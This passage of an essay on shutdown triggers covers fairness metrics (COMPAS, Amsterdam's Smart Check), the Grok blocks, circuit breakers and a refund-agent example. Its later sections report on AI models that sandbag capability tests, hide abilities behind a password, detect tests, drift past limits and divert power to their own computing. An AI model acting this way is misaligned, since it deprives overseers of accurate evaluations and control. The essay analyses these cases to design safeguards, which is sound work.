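| PPV | 350 of 500, or 70% | 210 of 300, or 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500, or 30% | 90 of 700, or 12.9% |

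This system is more than twice as likely to flag an innocent member of group A as an innocent member of group B, but its flags are right 70% of the time in both groups. A trigger on unequal false positive rates would therefore shut it down, while a trigger on unequal positive predictive value (PPV) would not.

Engineers cannot remove the conflict by adjusting the system. To lower group A's false positive rate to 12.9% while keeping its PPV at 70%, the system would have to miss 70% of the true cases in group A, compared with 30% in group B. If engineers instead kept the miss rate at 30% and improved the system's accuracy on group A, that group's PPV would rise to about 84%, and a flag would then be less reliable for group B than for group A. The false positive rate, miss rate and PPV can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or in special cases, such as a system that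 flags nobody or never flags anyone wrongly.

Whoever writes the trigger therefore has to decide which inequality is worse. An innocent person has reason to care most about the false positive rate, while an official who acts on the flags needs them to be equally reliable for everyone, which favours positive predictive value (PPV). Mathematically, they cannot both have what they want, and the choice between them has to be made on other grounds.

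### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the score, replied that its ratings were about equally reliable for both races. In ProPublica's data, 63% of black defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended, as did 59% of white defendants with that rating.

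Both sides were right about their own measure. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and COMPAS missed 28% of the black reoffenders and 48% of the white ones. With these rounded figures, Chouldechova's identity gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica reported. A county with a shutdown trigger based on false positive rates would have had to stop using COMPAS, while one that tolerated a difference of up to five percentage points in PPV would have kept using it.

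The base rates can be challenged because the data record arrests, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, the data overstate how many black defendants reoffended and make the score look more accurate for them than it is. In that case, equal positive predictive value in arrest data is weak evidence that the score predicts crime equally reliably across groups.

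No stated shutdown condition applied to COMPAS, so judges decided whether its use could continue. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing courts to keep using its risk scores, provided that the courts received written warnings about the tool's limits and that the score did not determine the sentence.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose the measure it would judge a system by before putting the system to use. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. An investigation can involve demands for bank statements and unannounced home visits. More than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main article of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review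 and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

To measure fairness, the city compared the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. This differs from the false positive rate, which divides by innocent people only. The city reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so different groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected a comparison of how often flags were wrong because it thought this focused too narrowly on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which sets out the investigation's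 methods, gives figures for the original model that show how much this choice mattered:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of innocent applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the measures in the first two rows and against Dutch applicants on the measure in the last. Lighthouse says that reducing bias on one such measure will always increase it on another. This claim is stronger than Chouldechova's result, which rules out equality between groups on all the measures but allows a more accurate model to narrow several gaps at once.

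The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also found that its caseworkers were biased in roughly the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. Engineers then changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and most of the gap by nationality disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not tested for it.

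In 2023 the city ran the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The journalists also found that it led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. Lighthouse thinks engineers could have stopped the model from flagging too many people by raising the score at which it flagged someone. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants.

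The city gives a milder account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement about performance, because data-protection law kept Lighthouse from seeing individual records. The city ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. It could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

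Calling the gap between women and men "inconclusive" is at least plausible. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

The people whom the model would screen had objected before any of these results. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard the city's plan in late 2021 and in March 2022 called for an end to it. Its members considered it discriminatory to use age as a risk factor, and objected that the city was using personal data without enough transparency or democratic control. They wrote that screening everyone was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The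 city removed age and some other variables and went ahead. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council, saying that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Amsterdam City Council, 2024).

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council backed him the following April. The team had wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink said he stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later said that he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

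The city had chosen the indicator in advance, but the decision depended on the strength of the evidence. Neither a pilot of 1,600 applications nor a much larger one can establish with certainty that a model doesn't discriminate. If certainty were required, almost any model would have to stop, and the caseworkers would have to stop too.

Stopping Smart Check meant going back to those caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that this was also a decision. Lighthouse adds that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. A fairness trigger works better if it requires the operator to keep measuring both the system and whatever would replace it, and to stop the system if it treats people less equally than the replacement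 would. This would not have satisfied the Participation Council, whose members thought the existing process was also discriminatory and objected to the screening itself.

### The blocking of Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026 two governments blocked access to an AI system on grounds of public morality. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, had been asking it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day.

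Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, cited human rights as her reason for blocking Grok. She called non-consensual sexual deepfakes "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the security of citizens", according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). A 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of electronic systems gave her the legal power to do so, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. Indonesia also has strict rules against sharing obscene material online.

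The Malaysian regulator relied more openly on decency. It described the images as "obscene, sexually explicit, indecent, grossly offensive, and non-consensual" (Fortune, 2026). It had sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, and judged the replies insufficient. The notices cited Section 233 of Malaysia's communications law, which restricts indecent and offensive content online (TechNode Global, 2026). The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told reporters that he had ordered the restriction himself after reading the regulator's report, and that it covered Grok but not the rest of X (Bernama, 2026).

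Consent and obscenity overlap as grounds for shutdown, but they do not cover all the same images. A trigger based on consent covers a sexual image of a real woman who never agreed to it, but not a sexual drawing of an invented character. A trigger based on obscenity may cover both, as well as a sexual image that an adult made of herself. Officials did not have to choose between the two standards because the images that caused the outcry violated both.

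The governments presented the blocks as temporary. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the conditions for return as compliance with domestic law and stronger preventive safeguards. Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, two days after a meeting with X. In Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator says X "has confirmed" that the required measures were in place. Indonesia announced a conditional return on 1 February, after X sent the ministry a letter describing its measures. An official quoted in Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry planned to test the measures continuously and to cut access again if violations continued, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*.

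Both governments therefore relied initially on the company's assurances when they restored access to Grok. Neither is reported to have set a measurable limit, such as how often Grok could comply with test requests to undress someone. The blocks also cut off people who used Grok for homework or programming, although the complaint was about images.

Other authorities treated the same conduct differently. RSIS reports that the Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January and classed undressing people in photographs as a cybercrime. The EU left Grok available and on 26 January opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

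### Whose morality counts

Perez's question of whose knowledge counts has a moral counterpart: whose values should a trigger express? The Grok and Amsterdam cases suggest four candidates.

Universal human rights apply to people whom nobody else represents. A woman whose photograph a stranger gives to Grok may live in a country without a law on deepfakes, and she may never have accepted X's terms of service. No company or majority vote can take away her rights, and judges in the SyRI case used a rights treaty to rule against their own government. But rights are stated so generally that they often don't settle a case. A right to equal treatment doesn't determine whether Amsterdam should have equalised wrongful flags among all applicants or among flagged ones. Privacy and free expression can also conflict, and judges in different countries will balance them differently. Rights may be more useful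 for setting an outer limit than for choosing a threshold within it.

Local law is more specific, and it has a claim to democratic legitimacy where voters can change it. People can read it in advance, and courts can review how officials apply it. It also lets societies differ about matters such as nudity, where there is no reason to expect one global answer. But a law may itself be unjust. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a shutdown condition based on Chinese law can protect the government from criticism. Local law is also poorly suited to harms that cross borders. Indonesia's block on Grok kept people in Indonesia from using it, but did not stop someone in another country from using it to make a sexual image of an Indonesian.

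A developer can act in every country at once, and it usually understands its system better than any regulator. If it publishes the values that its models should follow, customers can use them to choose between developers, and critics can point out when a model falls short. But xAI's chatbot Grok began producing pornographic depictions of real people even though the company's acceptable-use policy already prohibited them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which places the responsibility on users. A developer can also rewrite its values when they become expensive to follow. Published values are evidence of what a company has promised, but they are a weak basis for shutdown if only the company can act on them.

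The people affected by a system have the most direct claim, since they suffer its mistakes. They may also see things that experts miss. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others, approved Smart Check, while the Participation Council warned of discrimination. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told the journalists that such systems work only when people "buy into them". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because he thought its members were too afraid of another scandal. Even if he was right, their arguments should be examined rather than discounted. A harder problem is that the people affected don't all have the same interests. Going back to caseworkers may have been better for migrants and worse for women, and a council of 15 can't speak for all of the roughly 35,000 people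 on welfare in the city.

All four sources of authority support stopping the worst uses. Sexual images of real children violate human rights, the law of nearly every country and xAI's own policy, and the children and their families would be unlikely to object to a stop. A trigger with that much support can justify an immediate shutdown. If only one of the four supports a stop, as when an obscenity law forbids an image that harms no identifiable person, the case for a drastic response is much weaker and may justify only restricting one feature in one country.

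### Censorship and the technical alternative

Some critics would keep morality out of shutdown triggers altogether. *MCMC temporarily bans Grok over harmful AI-generated content* (oliviamiwil, 2026), a blog post that reproduces a Malaysian news report, carries the headline that Musk "decries 'censorship'". Musk has an obvious interest in the matter, but there are other reasons to worry about censorship. Words such as "indecent" and "grossly offensive" have no fixed limits, so an official can apply them to satire, sex education or a rival party's campaign. Blocking a chatbot also silences far more than deleting a post would, because it stops millions of lawful conversations along with the offending ones. A developer that fears a block may then make its model refuse anything doubtful, which censors users without an order that anyone could appeal against.

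The alternative would be to base the trigger only on technical facts. Anthropic asked for something like this during the dispute over Fable 5, when it said that any process for blocking a model should be, among other things, "grounded in technical facts", as Perez reports. Such facts can establish whether and how often a filter fails, but not how many failures are too many. Both sides knew that users could get round Fable 5's filters, but they disagreed about whether that justified a withdrawal. If the trigger were an error rate, someone would still have to decide which errors to count and whether a wrongful accusation is as bad as a missed fraud. COMPAS would pass or fail depending on that decision, even though every number involved is technical.

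This answers the claim that technical triggers are neutral, but not the worry about censorship. An official who must point to a measured failure cannot as easily stop a system merely because its output offends him. A moral trigger can offer much of the same protection if the people who write it state the value openly and define a breach narrowly. For Grok, the trigger could have been sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. Testers could use photographs of adult volunteers who had agreed to the test, and tell Grok that the people shown had not agreed to any editing. If Grok complied with requests for sexual images more often than a published limit allowed, xAI would have to switch off image editing but could leave the rest of the chatbot running. This trigger would not enforce Malaysia's wider rules on indecency, so a government that wanted to stop a system for breaking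 them would have to say so and defend that ground separately.

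## Rule-based triggers and how they fail

A condition fixed in advance is quick to apply, as well as protecting a developer from an official's personal dislikes. Perez describes an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. A limit on sales per minute in the broker's software could halt the agent in time, but a committee would be too slow. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues modelled a developer that uses AI agents to write its own code in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). In one failure they identified, the company correctly decides to stop an agent, but its procedure is so slow that the decision takes effect too late.

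A rule also makes it harder to excuse a risk once a launch is close, which was one of the arguments for stated risk limits. The developer can still ignore or rewrite the rule, but then it has to explain why. A rule also lets people prepare. A hospital that must withdraw its triage model after more than five misranked patients can call in extra nurses when the count reaches four. Outsiders who can see the readings can also check whether the rule was obeyed. They can hardly do that with xAI's present promise of an overall judgment.

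### When a rule is worth its cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the same choice in law. Kaplow defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour. The content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, is set afterwards, when a court decides what was reasonable. Rules usually take more effort to create because someone has to work out the answer in advance, while standards take more effort to use because everyone who wants to comply, and every judge who reviews a case, has to work it out again. Rules therefore suit cases that are frequent and similar.

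Suppose a company spends $50,000 working out a rule for stopping its agent's sessions, and $10 applying it to each alarm. A general standard would cost only $2,000 to write, but a panel would have to weigh each alarm at a cost of $500. The rule becomes cheaper overall from the 98th alarm. The monitor in the earlier example raised 10,089 alarms per million sessions, which would cost about $5 million to handle under the standard and about $150,000 under the rule. For a kind of accident that happens once in ten years, the standard would be far cheaper, and nobody could be confident of writing a rule that described the accident in advance.

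Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act in line with a rule than a standard when they can easily find out what the rule requires. He also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed either should be. A crude rule will often catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones, which is a common complaint about rules in general. But its drafters can add detail, and an official applying a general standard can make crude distinctions too.

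### Automatic shutdown in a process plant

Refineries and chemical plants have relied on rule-based triggers for decades. Suppose that the pressure in a reactor must not exceed 20 bar. The shutdown then works as follows:

1. Sensors measure the pressure continuously and send their readings to a logic unit, which is separate from the computer that runs the plant day to day.
2. The logic unit compares the readings with the limit. Many plants fit three sensors and act when two of them agree.
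3. When two readings exceed 20 bar, the unit cuts the current that holds the valves in their working positions. Springs then shut off the supply of material and open the valves for cooling or venting, in an order that engineers have worked out beforehand.
4. The reactor stays in this safe state until operators have found the cause and reset the system.

The vote in the second step reduces both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of wrongly reading high, the chance that at least two do so is about 0.03%. The same is true of wrongly reading low. As with two monitors on the same AI model, the gain disappears if the sensors share a weakness, such as residue that clogs all three.

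Because current holds the valves in place, a power cut or a broken wire also brings the reactor to its safe state. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice in the industry, although the technical standard does not require it. An equivalent rule for an AI agent would remove its access to payments whenever its monitor stopped reporting. The rule would guard against cases where the monitor crashed or was disabled, but any network fault that interrupted the reports would also cause a shutdown. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the two costs in the earlier formula.

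Attackers can target the shutdown system itself. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, that had been built to reprogram the safety controllers in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Plants therefore have other layers of protection. Operators can respond to an alarm before the automatic shutdown acts, and relief valves and physical containment remain if the shutdown fails.

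### Circuit breakers on US stock exchanges

Stock exchanges use rules to stop something much less predictable than a reactor. In the United States, all share trading halts when the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls too far below the previous day's close. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission made the present rules permanent, sets out three limits:

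| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading halts for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading halts for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading halts for the rest of the day | Trading halts for the rest of the day |

Nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified. The pause gives traders time to take in the news and the exchanges time to check that their systems are working properly.

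The 7% limit, in force on a trial basis since 2013, first halted trading in March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 set it off four times in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, records that the index crossed the limit at 9:34:13 on 9 March and that the auctions to restart trading began at 9:49:13. On 16 March the index crossed the limit one second after the market opened. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, but about 5,000 options trades went through late and were cancelled.

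An outsider can therefore confirm that the exchanges followed the rule, but it is harder to tell whether the rule helped. The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC agreed that the halts did not appear to have caused harm but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Its caution seems right, since no one can tell from four halts in one crisis what would have happened without them, and the working group was assessing its own members' system.

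### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a similar mechanism on 1 January 2016 and withdrew it a week later. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move halted it for the rest of the day (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*). On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the two limits at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for about 13 minutes that day. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

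The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts told the magazine that the limits were too low and too close together.

Many people suspected that the limits had sped up the selling. Someone who wants to sell and expects a halt has a reason to sell at once, while they still can. If enough people do this, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

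Several studies found signs of this magnet effect in China. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations of share trading. Prices tended to fall further as the market approached a limit, and the effect was larger before the all-day halt than before the 15-minute one, as one would expect if traders feared being unable to sell. Jian and colleagues studied index futures, which are contracts on the later value of a share index. Near a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, but the chance of a price fall and ordinary volatility did not change. They found no such link in a comparison period without the breaker, even though the index moved far enough then to have triggered it. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts failed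 to stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information.

The US evidence is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled a market in which volatility rises sharply near the limit, and they report that data support the model's predictions. In their model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that US traders traded less aggressively just before the halts of March 2020, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. WFE represents the exchanges that operate such breakers, but its finding is consistent with the fact that none of the four US halts led to a second halt.

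All the Chinese evidence comes from two trading days, so even 30 million observations provide few independent tests, and not every study of those days finds a magnet effect. The limits likely made the selling somewhat worse, but nobody can say by how much. Their spacing probably mattered. After the first Chinese halt, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market for the day, whereas in the United States the next limit is six points away and brings only another short pause. The index had also lost 45% in three months in 2015, so a daily fall of 5% was not especially rare.

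Publishing an AI trigger could have a similar effect. A developer whose system's test scores were approaching a limit might rush a release before the next test.

### Three drafts of a trigger for a refund agent

A rule for halting a market needs only one number. Most AI systems can go wrong in more ways than a market can, so a rule for shutting them down is harder to write. For example, an online shop might use an AI agent to read customers' complaints and issue refunds, usually about $10,000 worth a day. All the figures in this example are made up.

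The first draft of the trigger is "Suspend the agent if it issues excessive refunds." After a storm delays thousands of parcels, the agent pays out $30,000 in a day. The finance manager thinks this is excessive, but the head of customer service says the shop owed all of it. Both readings are correct because the draft doesn't define "excessive", and the agent keeps issuing refunds while they argue.

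In the second draft, the shop defines the problem and adds a number: "Suspend the agent if it pays more than $5,000 in mistaken refunds in one day." A clerk identifies the mistakes each evening by comparing the refunds with delivery records. The storm no longer matters, because those refunds were correct. But fraudsters discover that the agent accepts edited photographs of damaged goods. They spread out their claims to avoid attention, and the agent pays them $4,000 a day. After 30 days the shop has lost $120,000 without exceeding the limit on any day.

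The third draft adds a second limit, "or more than $15,000 in any period of 30 days," which would have caught the fraud on the fourth day, when the losses reached $16,000. Then a software update causes the agent to attach the wrong file to its confirmation emails, and hundreds of customers receive other people's names, addresses and order histories. Every refund is correct, so the clerk reports no mistakes, and the agent continues to run because the people who wrote the trigger considered only financial losses.

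Each draft is better than the one before it, and the third is probably worth having. A fourth could cover leaks of personal data, but it would still be incomplete.

### Incomplete lists

People who write a rule can list only the harms they think of. They can add a general clause, such as "or if the shift manager sees any other serious harm". This would cover the leaked addresses, but only if the manager noticed the leak, and it would bring back the vagueness of the first draft.

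Another remedy is to list what the agent may do and stop it when it does anything else. The refund agent might be allowed to look up an order, return money to the card that paid for it and send one of six standard emails without attachments. The first wrong attachment would then stop the agent, even though nobody had thought about privacy. Carlucci and colleagues assume a similar safeguard in their model developer, where an agent usually needs a person's approval for any command outside an approved list. Such a list causes many false alarms if the agent's work is varied, and staff then come under pressure to lengthen it. It also doesn't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as the fraudulent refunds, which all went to the cards that had paid for the orders.

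### Indicators that become targets

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more simply as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Suppose the shop judges its engineers by how rarely the refund trigger fires. They can adjust the agent to refuse every doubtful claim. Mistaken refunds then drop from $3,000 a week to $500, but the service gets worse because customers with valid claims go unpaid.

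An AI system can also distort an indicator on its own. Perez cites research showing that models can deliberately fail tests of dangerous capabilities when a high score would prevent their deployment. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless it received a secret password. Such a model would not trigger a capability threshold, however carefully the threshold was chosen.

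One safeguard is to pair each indicator with another that gets worse when someone games the first in the obvious way. The shop could count valid claims that the agent refused as well as false ones that it paid, and have someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the result do the counting. Developers can also keep test questions secret and change them often. But each new indicator produces more false alarms. Secret tests also reduce the predictability and openness that make rules attractive, and they don't help against a model that can tell when it is being tested.

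### Gradual drift

The fraud against the refund agent stayed below a daily limit because each day's loss was small. An agent's own conduct can also change gradually. Perez argues that in realistic conditions agents resist shutdown less often than they drift, taking one sensible-looking step after another until they have crossed a line. Such drift is sometimes predictable, and he cites a simple monitor, tested by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori, that detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

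Some triggers cannot detect drift. If an agent's error rate grows by 3% a week, a trigger that fires when the rate is 10% higher than in the previous week will never fire, even though after a year the rate will be more than four and a half times its original level. A trigger can catch this drift by comparing each week with a fixed starting point, or by adding up small excesses over a long period, as the third draft did.

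A fixed baseline becomes less useful as the agent's work changes, and the agent may influence it. Carlucci and colleagues describe a coding agent whose output gradually makes up more of a company's software, including the tests and documents that reviewers use to judge its later work. A systematic mistake by the agent may become part of the standard for judging that work.

The safeguards can drift too. In the same model, staff grant more and more exceptions to the agent's restrictions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The number of reviewers stays the same while the agent writes more code. Each decision is reasonable but weakens control. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly report figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. They worked from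 public documents, without access to developers' internal records, so they can describe how this drift could happen but not how common it is.

### Limits that go out of date

A sound limit can become a bad one when conditions change. The first US circuit breakers, in 1988, halted trading after the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. Share prices rose so much over the next nine years that 250 points became a much smaller percentage fall. Regulators raised the limit to 350 points in early 1997, but when the breaker first halted trading that October, the market had fallen by only 4.5%.

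From 1998 the exchanges used percentages instead, which adjust automatically to the level of the market. The first limit was 10%, so it was not triggered on 6 May 2010, when prices plunged by 9% and rebounded. The SEC approved the present 7% limit in 2012. The permanent rules also require the exchanges to send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt, and to review the mechanism after a fall of 5%. The review is useful because a limit that is never triggered provides little evidence about whether it is set at the right level.

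AI systems can change much faster than share prices. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a developer installs a new model, monitors tuned to the old one may immediately be out of date. The developer could let every limit expire when the model changes, and keep the new model under tighter restrictions until someone has tested it and set new limits, but this is hard to sustain if upgrades arrive every few weeks. Each revision also gives people who find the limits inconvenient a chance to relax them.

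### Stops that do harm

If the refund agent stops halfway through a payment, the shop's records may show a refund that the bank never sent. Halting a chemical plant abruptly creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Standards for industrial machinery therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and cutting it only after a controlled halt. For the refund agent, a controlled halt would mean accepting no new complaints, completing or reversing open payments, withdrawing the agent's access to the payment system and passing the remaining complaints to staff.

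Turning the refund agent off is fairly safe once the payments are in order, but other systems cannot be turned off safely. Perez imagines a misaligned agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing. This shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Even after the agent is halted, the plants take days to recover, and the population has no other supply.

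Whoever writes a trigger needs to plan what will take over when the system stops, and to practise the switch while nothing is wrong. A fallback costs money even if nobody ever needs it, and staff who rarely do the work by hand become worse at it. A controlled halt also gives a dangerous system more time to act than an immediate one does. An operator may need both kinds of stop, with the immediate one used when each further minute of operation is likely to do more harm than stopping abruptly.

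### A system that shuts itself down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores a trigger that would fire when an AI system became too capable, without anyone having to measure its capability. Developers would make being shut down the system's main goal, and useful work a second goal to pursue if it failed at the first. They would place the system inside two barriers, with a shutdown button between them. The outer barrier would be as strong as possible, and the inner one just weak enough that a system with any worrying ability could get through to the button. For example, developers worried about unrestricted internet access could set up a web page that shut the system down as soon as it visited.

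If an AI system wanted to be shut down, a weak version could not reach the shutdown button and would do the useful work instead, while a dangerously capable version would switch itself off. A system with this goal would have a reason to reveal its abilities, whereas one that wanted to keep running might hide them during a test.

Conitzer presents this as an addition to other safety measures and lists the assumptions it depends on. Developers must have anticipated every dangerous ability and provided an easier way out for each, so an incomplete list is a problem here too. Capabilities must not increase so much from one system to the next that the first system to get through the inner barrier is already dangerous. The system must also actually pursue the goal it was given and press the button at once.

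Conitzer's last assumption is that developers will then stop building stronger systems, and he doubts they would. They might restart only after studying what had happened and understanding it, which he thinks could be reasonable. But they might also just strengthen the inner barrier and switch the system back on, which would make the safeguard pointless. He fears an arms race in which developers do this repeatedly, each accepting a bigger risk than the last.

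## Judgement-based triggers and how they fail

The main advantage of a judgement-based trigger is that a person can respond to a danger nobody listed. When the refund agent emailed customers' addresses to strangers, every number in its trigger was still normal, but a shift manager who opened one of the emails would have seen the problem at once.

A person can also weigh the harm that a stop would do at a particular moment. Suppose the hospital's triage model misranks a sixth patient an hour after a train crash. Under the rule, nurses would go back to the paper protocol just as dozens of injured people arrived. The senior doctor might do better to keep using the model until the rush was over and have a colleague check its rankings.

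### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators had to use their judgement in deciding whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, because no rule set a number of crashes that required it. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both crashed within minutes of take-off. China and Indonesia grounded their fleets on 11 March, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did, when evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking suggested that the two flights had behaved alike.

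Nobody had established the cause of the crashes by 11 March. The Chinese regulator and the FAA knew much the same facts, but the FAA wanted stronger evidence before acting. Two similar crashes of a new model were enough for China, while the FAA waited for data that connected them. Investigators later traced both crashes to the same flight-control software, so the countries that acted early were right. The two-day wait in the United States caused no deaths only because no third aircraft crashed in that time.

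The more serious delay came after the first crash. In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, a figure that a US House committee disclosed a year later. The FAA had told pilots how to respond if the software misbehaved, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Because regulators were free to use their own judgement, the FAA could hold back in December, just as regulators could act on preliminary evidence the following March. A risk threshold agreed beforehand might have forced a grounding in December.

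### Landings that pilots should abandon

Pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, even though they have a fairly exact condition to follow. By a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud, the aircraft must be on the right path, close to its target speed, ready to land and not descending too fast. If it fails any of these conditions, the crew should climb away.

The written condition is close to a rule, but the crew still has to act on it, and most crews seem to judge instead whether the landing will work out. It nearly always does, so they learn that continuing is safe. A crew that runs off a runway has usually seen many similar approaches end well. Some of the crews who continue may be right to do so, because climbing away uses fuel and time and is an unfamiliar manoeuvre with its own risks. But 97% is far too many for all of them to be sensible exceptions.

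Failures to stop seem to be common with AI systems too. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Some of the classifications may be wrong because two language models made them, following a protocol fixed in advance. When a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the main obstacle was a lack of legal authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and a lack of technical means for physical harms and AI agents.

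### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had the authority and the means to hold back an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company checked such updates. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests mainly checked whether the model might help malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model to get a feel for its behaviour, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". A small number of users then tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with reactions to the old one.

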